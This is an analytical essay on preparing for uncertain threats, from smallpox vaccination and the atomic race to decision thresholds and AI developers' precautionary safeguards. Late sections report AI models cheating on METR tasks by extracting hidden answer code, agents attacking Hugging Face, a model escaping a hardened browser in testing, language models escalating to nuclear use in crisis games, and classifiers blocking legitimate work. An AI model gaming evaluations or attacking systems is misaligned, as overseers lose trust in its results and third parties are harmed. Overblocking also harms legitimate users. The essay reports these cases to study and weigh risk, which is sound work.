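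The vaccine contained a live relative of the smallpox virus, and its risks were well known. In the 1960s it had killed one or two of every million people who received it for the first time. At that rate, vaccinating 10 million people might have caused 10 to 20 deaths. Vaccination was well worth that risk if an attack was likely, but it would have done only harm if nobody had the virus.

By the end of 2003 only 39,213 civilians had received the vaccine, about 8 per cent of the first target. In a 2005 study in JAMA, Christine Casey and colleagues counted 822 reports of adverse events among roughly 38,000 people vaccinated between January and October. A hundred were serious, including 85 hospital stays and three deaths. Such reports do not prove that the vaccine caused the events. However, 21 people had inflammation of the heart, which doctors had not expected from the older data, and cases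 in the much larger military programme supported the link. At the same rate, 10 million vaccinations would have produced about 5,500 cases of heart inflammation, though most patients recover.

Several things stopped the programme. Hospitals worried that vaccinated staff would infect weak patients. Until the end of April 2003, no federal scheme compensated volunteers harmed by the vaccine. The heart cases appeared in March, and by the summer American forces had occupied Iraq without finding any smallpox. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, concluded in 2005 that officials had never properly explained why the programme was necessary. Officials had asked health workers to accept the vaccine's known risks because of secret evidence about a smallpox threat of unknown size, and most declined.

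Stockpiling vaccine was a safer precaution. Vaccination can still protect people during the first few days after exposure, so a country with enough stored vaccine can wait for the first case before it vaccinates widely. The United States also bought that stockpile, and storing it harmed nobody.

### Racing a rival who is behind

If a defender thinks a rival is about to gain a dangerous weapon, the obvious response is to build it first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier, Germany had excellent physicists, and it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

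In 1942, German officials decided not to try to build an atomic bomb on an industrial scale. American officials did not know this, and the United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project. Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* treats the project as a race against an opponent who had dropped out, and compares it with the response to the missile gap.

In November 1944 an Allied scientific mission examined captured papers in Strasbourg and found that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because his reason for joining had gone, but almost nobody else left. By then the project had its own momentum and the bomb might also be used against Japan, so correcting the estimate changed very little. The weak response to the correction is a more useful warning than the original error. Nobody could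 have known in 1939 what Germany would decide three years later, but a government that starts a race because of an estimate can plan what it will do if the estimate is revised down.

American officials and executives have described AI as a race with China since at least 2017. That November, Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, predicted China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. In 2021 the Pentagon's former software chief, Nicolas Chaillan, said the United States had no chance against China in AI within 15 to 20 years and that the contest was in effect already over.

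Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks such judgements measure the wrong thing because they are based on papers, patents and leading laboratories, which show how well a country invents. A technology with many uses, such as electricity or computing, adds to national power mainly when ordinary firms, hospitals and offices adopt it. Adoption takes decades and requires many engineers of average skill. In a 2023 article on China's "diffusion deficit", Ding found that China ranked far lower on adoption than on invention. He argued that the same mistake had led people to overrate the Soviet Union after the Second World War and to underrate the United States in the late nineteenth century.

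Ding's argument concerns long-term economic power, but a dangerous capability may need very little diffusion, since one competent military unit with one good model could use it in a cyberattack. China's diffusion deficit may also shrink. In August 2025 the Chinese government set a target of 70 per cent adoption by 2027 for certain AI applications.

The early forecasts about invention were too high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found in early 2026 that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had reached the same level an average of seven months later, with a range of 4 to 14 months. China therefore had not taken the lead by 2025, contrary to Schmidt's prediction. But some reassurances were also too strong. "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", a June 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs* by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding,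 presented Chinese language models as far behind and dependent on American work. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that anyone could download and that was nearly as good as the best OpenAI had on sale.

Westerners who said that China was already winning overestimated Chinese AI, while some of their critics underestimated how quickly Chinese companies could follow. A seven-month lag is an average over tests, which may overstate the ability of a model tuned to do well on them. It also doesn't measure how many people can use the model at once, which is limited by China's smaller supply of advanced chips.

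China's intentions are a separate matter, as Soviet intentions were in 1960. Leicht wrote in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party did not treat AI laboratories like its military contractors and might be aiming mainly for commercial success. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China still did not seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Both judgements could be wrong if China has secret projects.

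A company or country that thinks a rival is close behind leaves itself less time for safety tests. Suppose a developer wants six months to test a model but will not risk losing its lead. If its true lead is seven months, it can finish. If it believes the lead is only two months, it will release the model after two and skip four months of testing it had time for. China might then speed up in response, which would make the race close. Leicht sees a similar effect in predictions that national security agencies will soon take over AI development. Companies and campaigners adjust their plans to fit the prediction, which makes it more likely to come true.

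However, better information does not always slow a race. In their mathematical model *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that teams could take more risks when they knew each other's progress. A team may cut safety work to catch up if it learns it is slightly behind, but may be more careful if it doesn't know its position. Although the finding depends on the model's assumptions, including that a team can choose to move faster by being less safe, it is still a reason to doubt that accurate estimates of Chinese AI would be enough to prevent a dangerous race.

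### Instability from belief alone

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being sure that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. Many nuclear-armed countries hide some of their weapons on submarines or on trucks that move around. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, a US research organisation, considered what would happen if AI could find these weapons by combining images from satellites, drones and other sensors. Drawing on workshops with experts on AI and nuclear security, they concluded that a government would feel threatened if it believed a rival's AI could do this, even if the AI did not work.

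Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and thinks that 20 survivors would be enough to deter an attack. Its enemy can actually find 30 of them, which leaves 70. But the country believes that the enemy's AI can find 90, which leaves only 10. It then has reasons to build more missiles, to send its launchers out at the first sign of tension, or to prepare to fire as soon as its radar indicates an attack. All these steps have drawbacks, and the last makes accidental war more likely, even though the enemy could never find 90 launchers.

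The enemy cannot easily correct the mistake. It could prove that its AI is weak only by revealing how the system works, and it may prefer to look strong. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Satellite photographs eventually showed how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but no photograph could show how well a program recognises a camouflaged launcher.

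Later assessments disagree more about whether AI threatens nuclear forces than about whether fear of that threat is dangerous. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who worry that AI might locate submarines or make missile defences nearly perfect, and also the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker. They add that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to shoot in a crisis. In his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist argued that AI might help the side that hides, because it can also produce decoys and false signals. If he is right, governments that fear for their launchers are overestimating the threat, and the best remedy is to invest in deception, which is cheaper and less provocative than more missiles.

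The argument is still largely theoretical. Nobody has shown that a nuclear power changed its alert level because of a mistaken belief about AI, and countries that keep such decisions secret would not announce such a change. Governments have also taken some steps to reduce the risk. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

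Some alarms about AI and nuclear war may be exaggerated. In several studies, researchers asked ordinary language models to act as leaders in a crisis, and the models escalated unpredictably, often to nuclear weapons. Panter reports a counter-study in which simple instructions such as "be cautious" made escalation much less common. That result weakens the claim that language models are inherently prone to escalate, but it is not very reassuring if a few words in an instruction can decide whether a model recommends a nuclear attack.

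### Lost credibility after false alarms

If a defender warns of an attack that does not come, people may ignore the next warning. Britain's evacuation of 1939 may be an example. Nearly 1.5 million people left the cities under the official scheme, only 45 per cent of the number expected, according to The Spectator (1950). No bombs fell, and by January 1940 well over half had gone home. Many mothers refused to leave again when the raids began. Disbelief in the warnings may not have been the reason, because evacuation had also split up families and put them in strangers' houses.

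London's air-raid sirens sounded 1,224 times during the war. In several South London boroughs bombed in December 1940, only about half of the people with a shelter nearby and time to reach it went there. The Ministry of Home Security estimated that if they had all gone, certain common bombs would have killed or seriously injured half as many people. By April 1941, its researchers in two boroughs saw that people took very little notice of a siren unless they could hear aircraft or guns. People had reason to stay in bed, since most alerts brought no bomb to a given street and everyone needed to sleep.

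Psychologists call this the false-alarm effect, or the cry-wolf effect. In laboratory experiments described in his 1984 book, Shlomo Breznitz told people to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he repeated the threat, they showed weaker physical signs of fear. People who react less in a laboratory may still heed a real warning at home.

Tornado warnings give better evidence, because most are false alarms and the share varies from place to place. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths where recent warnings had more often been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a typical difference between places, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But the same people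 had little idea how often their local warnings had been false, so it is unclear how the false alarms could have influenced them.

Other studies found that false alarms had little or no effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned residents of South Carolina in 1996, after two hurricanes had threatened the state and missed it. The first false alarm had discouraged few people from leaving before the second storm, and most used several sources to decide for themselves. A 2019 survey of the southeastern United States by JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found no clear link between a county's false-alarm rate and what people did when they received a tornado warning.

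The evidence suggests that false alarms have a modest effect that depends on the situation. People seem to forgive a false alarm when they can see that the danger was real and narrowly missed them, as with a hurricane that turns out to sea. Warnings about a new technology are seldom followed by such a visible near miss. They may also take years to prove wrong, and by then the people who heard them may remember only that experts had been worried before.

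The wording of a warning may matter more than how often warnings are false. In experiments published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide whether to treat roads against ice after reading a forecast. Fewer false alarms made people slightly more willing to follow the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more. When no ice forms, people who were told there was a 20 per cent chance of it have less reason to think the forecaster was wrong than people who were told to expect it.

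## When it is right to prepare for more than you expect

A council that hears there is a 20 per cent chance of ice may be right to grit its roads. It can believe that ice is unlikely and still prepare for it, because gritting costs much less than a night of crashes.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a loss L will happen with probability p, and a measure costing C would remove a share r of that loss. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected total is C + p(1 − r)L. The measure is worth taking when the second figure is smaller:

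1. C + p(1 − r)L < pL
2. C < prL
3. p > C / (rL)

A defensive measure is worth its cost when the probability of harm is above C / (rL), the decision threshold. Say a hospital can buy offline copies of its records for £1 million (C). A ransomware attack would cost it £50 million (L), and the copies would halve that loss (r = 0.5). The threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 50), or 4 per cent. A manager who thinks an attack is very unlikely, with a 5 per cent chance, should still buy the copies.

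| True chance of an attack | Expected cost without the copies | Expected cost with them | Average gain from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £1.0 million | £1.5 million | −£0.5 million |
| 4% | £2.0 million | £2.0 million | 0 |
| 5% | £2.5 million | £2.25 million | £0.25 million |
| 10% | £5.0 million | £3.5 million | £1.5 million |

If the true chance is 2 per cent, buying wastes an average of £0.5 million, whereas if it is 10 per cent, a hospital that does not buy misses out on an average of £1.5 million. A manager who does not know which figure is right should therefore buy unless she is more than 75 per cent sure that it is the lower one.

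By the same rule, a precaution may not be worth taking. If the copies removed only a tenth of the loss, the threshold would rise to 20 per cent, so overrating a defence is as misleading as overrating the threat. C must also include any harm the measure does, such as the illnesses that followed smallpox vaccination in 2003.

### Biased actions and biased beliefs

Some psychologists think people evolved to overestimate certain dangers because underestimating them did much more harm. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) explains this idea, called error management theory, using a snake as an example. A walker sees a long thin shape in the grass. One such shape in ten is a snake and the rest are sticks. Jumping away from a stick uses 1 unit of energy, and failing to jump away from a snake does as much harm as losing 50.

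The walker should jump if the ratio P(what she sees | snake) / P(what she sees | stick) is above (0.9 / 0.1) × (1 / 50), which is 0.18. She should therefore jump even if a stick is five times more likely than a snake to look like that. This means jumping whenever the chance of a snake, after allowing for how rare snakes are, is above about 2 per cent. Most of her jumps will be false alarms. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse called this the smoke-detector principle, because people put up with a detector that goes off over burnt toast so that it never misses a fire.

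There is some evidence of such biases in perception. In John Neuhoff's experiments, people judged sounds that were growing louder to be closer than fading sounds at the same distance. The theory also predicts the opposite bias when false alarms are the worse mistake. Scientists, for example, demand strong evidence before they accept a discovery, and so miss some real ones.

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, objected that unequal costs justify a biased action but not a biased belief. A walker who knows that the chance of a snake is exactly 3 per cent will jump without having overestimated it. In their model, the lowest probability at which someone should act is 1 / (1 + z), where z is the cost of wrongly doing nothing divided by the cost of wrongly acting. For the hospital, failing to buy the copies before an attack costs £24 million (the £25 million they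 would have saved, less their price), and buying them needlessly costs £1 million. So z is 24 and the threshold is 1/25, the same 4 per cent as before.

Error management theory therefore adds something new only if people cannot act cautiously on an accurate belief, so that a false belief is the best way to make them careful. Johnson (2013) defends this stronger claim, arguing that people needed to evolve biases to behave well. This may be true of a walker with half a second to react, but a ministry or company has weeks. It can record its estimate and its decision in separate documents, so it does not need to inflate the estimate to be cautious.

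McKay and Efferson also showed that behaviour reveals very little about belief. A government that buys a large stock of vaccine may think an attack is likely, or it may think an attack is unlikely but would be terrible, and the purchase would look the same either way.

### When the margin gets into the estimate

Suppose the hospital's analyst believes the chance of an attack is 2 per cent, but reports 4 per cent because an attack would be so damaging. Her manager doubles the figure again for the same reason. The board sees 8 per cent, which is above the 4 per cent threshold, and buys the copies. At the analyst's real estimate, the copies are not worth their price. The threshold already included the damage, through L, so the analyst and her manager each counted it again.

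A year later, a new analyst who adds no margin reports 2 per cent. The board cannot tell whether the threat has fallen by three-quarters or the analyst has simply left out the margin. It may credit its own defences, or suspect a cover-up, as some senators did in 1960 when the missile estimates fell after the "yardstick" had changed. If the analysts who study flooding never added a margin, the board will also misjudge how the two threats compare and move money to the wrong one.

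The way an organisation scores a test can create a safety margin. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model released that February, explains that the company counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and refused 30 would score 90. OpenAI does this so that refusals do not hide what a model can do, which is reasonable because a criminal may find a way round them. But the model would probably have got some of those 30 wrong.

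This margin also varies. On one biology test, GPT-5.3-Codex refused 8.3 per cent of the questions and an earlier model refused 30 per cent, so the rule could raise the earlier model's score by far more. OpenAI publishes the refusal rates, so readers can remove the margin. A more accurate method is to test a version of the model trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did in many of its tests of ChatGPT agent.

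### Precaution without a probability

The decision threshold of 4 per cent does not help a planner who can only put the chance of harm between 0.1 and 20 per cent, because the threshold lies inside that range. Planners call this deep uncertainty. The best-known guide for such cases is the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

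A stricter version, called maximin, is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Used alone, it gives almost no weight to price. By this rule, the hospital should pay even £24 million for its offline copies, because its worst case would then be a loss of £49 million instead of £50 million. Yet that price makes sense only if an attack is at least 96 per cent likely. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin in a 2006 article, but only for cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the people deciding care little about gains beyond the safe minimum, and the other options could end in something unacceptable.

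Nassim Taleb and colleagues made a different argument in 2014, based on the risk of ruin. A society can recover from most losses, so they average out over time, but it cannot recover from its own destruction. A 1 per cent risk of ruin each year compounds to a 63 per cent risk over a century. The arithmetic is correct, but people still have to judge which technologies could cause ruin. Taleb's group applied the argument to genetically modified crops, which major scientific bodies considered about as safe as conventional ones.

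Cass Sunstein objects to strict versions of the precautionary principle because precautions carry risks of their own. When a regulator approves medicines slowly, some patients are spared side effects, but others die waiting. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths in the following year. A principle that forbids any action with an uncertain risk would forbid both flying and driving.

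This objection applies strongly to AI that finds software flaws, because companies can use it to repair their programs and criminals can use it to break into them. A developer that restricts the AI slows both groups. If the restriction slows defenders more, r is negative, and the precaution increases the expected loss.

Sunstein does not object to the Rio version. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, he accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as planners also consider the cost. He and Gardiner therefore disagree mainly about how often the conditions for maximin hold.

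Planners can also choose the option they would regret least. If the chance of an attack is 0.1 per cent, a hospital that buys the copies wastes £975,000 on average. If it is 20 per cent, a hospital that does not buy them forgoes £4 million on average. The larger regret comes from not buying, so the hospital should buy at £1 million. By the same method, it should refuse at £24 million. But the answer depends heavily on the top of the range. If the highest plausible chance were 5 per cent, not buying would forgo only £250,000, and the hospital should not buy. An analyst who raises the top of the range can therefore change the decision without anyone noticing.

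### The break-even test

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart proposed a way to use the decision threshold without estimating p. They calculate how often attacks would have to happen for a measure to pay for itself, then ask whether that rate is believable.

The 2011 book *Terror, Security, and Money* calculates how many attacks would have to be likely each year to justify the roughly $75 billion a year that the United States had added to its homeland security spending since 2001. It assumes that the extra money removed 45 per cent of the risk, and that an attack like the failed car bombing of Times Square in 2010 would have done $100 million of damage. The spending would then pay for itself only if there would otherwise be 1,667 such attacks a year (75,000 / (0.45 × 100)), or more than four a day.

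The result depends on the size of the attack. At $200 billion, a common estimate for the attacks of September 2001, the break-even rate is about five attacks in six years. At $5 trillion, which a nuclear explosion in a large city might cost, it is one attack in thirty years. Someone who thinks terrorists could get a nuclear weapon may therefore accept a budget that looks absurd if the threat is car bombs. The test does not settle whether terrorists could get a nuclear weapon, but it shows that the argument over the budget should be about that risk.

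A judgment about a whole budget also may not apply to each item in it. In earlier work on aviation, Stewart and Mueller compared two responses to the same threat and calculated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, while armed air marshals cost about $180 million.

### Safeguards for AI models that might be dangerous

Frontier AI developers have faced this kind of decision several times since 2025. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), multiple companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These are precautionary safeguards, which a developer applies without having shown that the dangerous capability exists.

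In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It had found that its previous model did not need them but thought near-future models might, and it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 did. Anthropic's policy required the protections unless it could show that a model was well below the danger threshold, so it acted as if Opus 4 might have crossed that threshold. Programs called classifiers screened questions and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft.

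Anthropic reported a "moderate" increase in computing and warned that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions. It limited these drawbacks by targeting long, detailed assistance rather than single facts, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started work on the protections before any of its models needed them. This gave it time to find faults, which would have been useful even if Opus 4 had proved harmless.

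Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. Its earlier models had been close to the threshold and the new one was slightly better, and OpenAI judged that several small improvements could together push a model past it. That is a good reason for caution, since a developer that looks at each improvement only in isolation might never notice that a model has passed the threshold.

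The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending others to experts for review. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's Boaz Barak thought releasing the system without them would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI did not quantify the burden of the safeguards, some of which presumably fell on biologists with legitimate questions. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security organisation, recommended the decision as an example to other developers. In August, OpenAI applied the same precaution to GPT-5, still without definitive evidence.

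GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It passed three sets of tests: competition puzzles, attacks on web applications, and longer attacks on simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for the previous model. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for the High level, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target. The model solved none of a separate set of multi-stage scenarios run by Irregular, an outside security laboratory. OpenAI therefore had good evidence that the model was skilled, and assumed that the skill might extend to defended networks.

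Users bore part of the burden. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, monitors sent suspicious requests to a weaker model, sometimes by mistake. Users who lost access could regain it by proving their identity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of requests. It also offered $10 million of free use to developers working on cyber defence, according to Fortune (2026).

The model's launch shows how easily people can mistake a precaution for an estimate. The system card says OpenAI could not be certain the model had reached the High level, but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Someone who read only the announcement would have thought OpenAI had measured the model at that level.

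OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that, after a few days of preliminary tests on GPT-6 Astra, the company could not rule out "Critical" ability, its highest level. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. As a precaution, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It continued testing, and the results confirmed what the precaution had assumed.

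On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. The evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026) was much stronger than in August. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system by combining flaws it had found. In another test it used two unknown flaws that the testers had not planted. The classification still relied on an assumption, though a smaller one, because the definition of Critical refers to "many" systems and the published examples covered only a few.

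The precautions were also more burdensome than those for earlier models. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers its most advanced cyber abilities. It monitored every external task in which Astra used tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". The monitoring could also stop harmless work, including work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that ChatGPT users might get to review a flagged action, but tasks run through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. A two-week pause in some training was not one of these burdens, because OpenAI attributed it to a July incident in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that OpenAI tightened its controls after that incident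 and again when it realised Astra might be Critical.

If the August tests had shown that the model lacked the suspected capabilities, OpenAI would have lost a few weeks on part of its work. That delay would have been minor compared with the risk of letting people use a model with those capabilities under weak controls. But one confirmed warning does not show that the earlier precautions were also necessary.

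It is harder to say whether any of these decisions met the rule p > C / (rL), because neither company's announcements gave a figure for p, C, r or L. "Cannot rule out" fits a probability of 1 per cent as well as one of 60 per cent. No finite set of tests can rule out a capability, so anyone who uses the phrase must have in mind some probability low enough to ignore. A capability is also only the first step from a model to an attack. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many developers' thresholds rest on capability alone and have little connection to evidence of harm. They propose Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of each step and update them as evidence arrives. This would give planners a value for p, though an analyst could still inflate it by overestimating the probability of each step.

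The break-even test would be a useful start. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer and its users $100 million a year and would halve the loss from an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The safeguard pays for itself if the chance of such an attack is above a threshold of 2 per cent a year. If it hinders defenders so much that it removes only 5 per cent of the loss, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. A developer that would bear only a tenth of the damage has a threshold ten times higher than society's, so a purely selfish company would take too few precautions even if its estimates were perfect.

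### Making mistakes cheaper

Planners can often reduce the cost of a wrong decision more easily than they can improve the estimate behind it, for example by choosing measures they can reverse. If the hospital can rent its offline copies and cancel after three months, a false alarm costs £250,000 instead of £1 million.

For an AI developer, restrictions are usually easier to reverse than releases. A company that runs a model on its own servers can start with a few trusted users and admit more each month, but it cannot take back weights once it has published them. This favours starting with too much restriction, provided the developer later loosens it. Reversing a precaution can take longer than imposing it, as British hospitals found in 1939 when they emptied beds more quickly than they could fill them again.

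A second way is to commit in stages. The hospital could pay £100,000 to have a copying system designed and a supplier on call, and spend the other £900,000 only if criminals begin to attack similar hospitals. If they never do, it has lost a tenth of the full price. Storing smallpox vaccine worked the same way. The method fails if no warning comes before the disaster, or if the second stage takes longer to complete than the attackers need to strike.

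The third way is to buy information. Suppose the manager thinks the chance of attack is equally likely to be 2 or 10 per cent. If she buys the copies now, her average gain is £500,000, halfway between a loss of £500,000 at 2 per cent and a gain of £1.5 million at 10 per cent. If she could first use a perfect test to find out which figure was right, she would buy only if it was 10 per cent, and her average gain would be £750,000. The test is worth up to the difference, £250,000. If her two figures were 6 and 10 per cent, it would be worth nothing, because she would buy the copies either way. OpenAI's tests of Astra in August were valuable because the result could change the terms on which it released the model.

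Information helps only if someone has agreed to act on it. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold. A developer can go further by naming in advance the test result that would end a precaution and the date by which it will check for that result.

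## Whether forecasts about AI have been too high or too low

Comparisons of past AI forecasts with results have found both overestimates and underestimates, so planners can't correct for the errors by lowering every forecast. The direction of the error depends partly on whether people were predicting test scores, how useful AI would be at work, or how much harm it would do.

### Test scores

The website AI Digest ran a survey around the end of 2024 in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their median forecasts with what happened.

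| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
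| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Of the five test forecasts, two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The high one, for SWE-bench, may have been off partly because the test was faulty. According to The Decoder, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed and found in February 2026 that at least 59 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the test's 500 problems, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84 per cent.

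These forecasters expected faster progress than most people did. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A more varied group made less accurate forecasts about a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and others, along with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the top score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems. The best model had solved none of the hard problems when *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the test. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

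The forecast was clearly too low for the question asked, but the score is weaker evidence about the model's ability. A reader pointed out under the Institute's post that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of 15 problems, while a forecast of 14 per cent amounts to about two. A model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would still solve five or more about one time in twenty, and when several models take the test, it is more likely that at least one will score that high by chance. The problems also change over time, so a later set could be harder. Still, the Institute had found earlier that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY tests.

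Mathematicians were surprised too. In November 2024 Terence Tao, one of the most distinguished, said he thought FrontierMath's hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". The best score on the whole test was then about 2 per cent, and the next month OpenAI announced a model that scored about 24 per cent. Epoch AI later added a harder section, Tier 4, on which the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, as the technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

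People seem to forecast poorly when they judge a test by how hard it looks to them. Many people in the survey who gave low forecasts for Cybench explained that the puzzles were difficult. The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, perhaps because forecasters could see that the score had just jumped.

### Changes to the measurements

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of progress, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that METR expects a model to complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for two hours or do every job that takes a person two hours. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark.

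METR assumes the chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Until March 2026, METR's calculation wrongly penalised steep curves, so all the curves came out too flat. For a strong model that succeeds at most of the available tasks, a flatter curve falls to one half at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too long. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

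Other reasonable choices affect the result more. For recent models, using a different curve reduces the horizon by up to 35 per cent. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cuts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Such changes mostly fall within METR's stated margins of error, which are very wide. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. One of the measure's main authors complained in METR's January 2026 note that many people overstated the measure's precision.

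By June the result could depend almost entirely on a scoring rule. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated three horizons:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
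| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. A forecast of a 40-hour horizon would have been too high under the first rule and far too low under the third.

### Usefulness at work

The clearest overestimate comes from a randomised trial of programmers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

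AI slowed the developers down, yet after weeks of using it they still thought it had saved them time, so workers' own reports are poor evidence of how much AI helps. The size of the slowdown is less certain, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent, and the result applies to experts working on code they knew well. In an earlier trial at Google, in 2024, 96 engineers did the same task. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, estimated that AI shortened it by about 21 per cent, also with a large margin of error.

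METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 per cent less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown. METR thought the estimates probably understated the time saved, because some developers refused to join a trial that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants also said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

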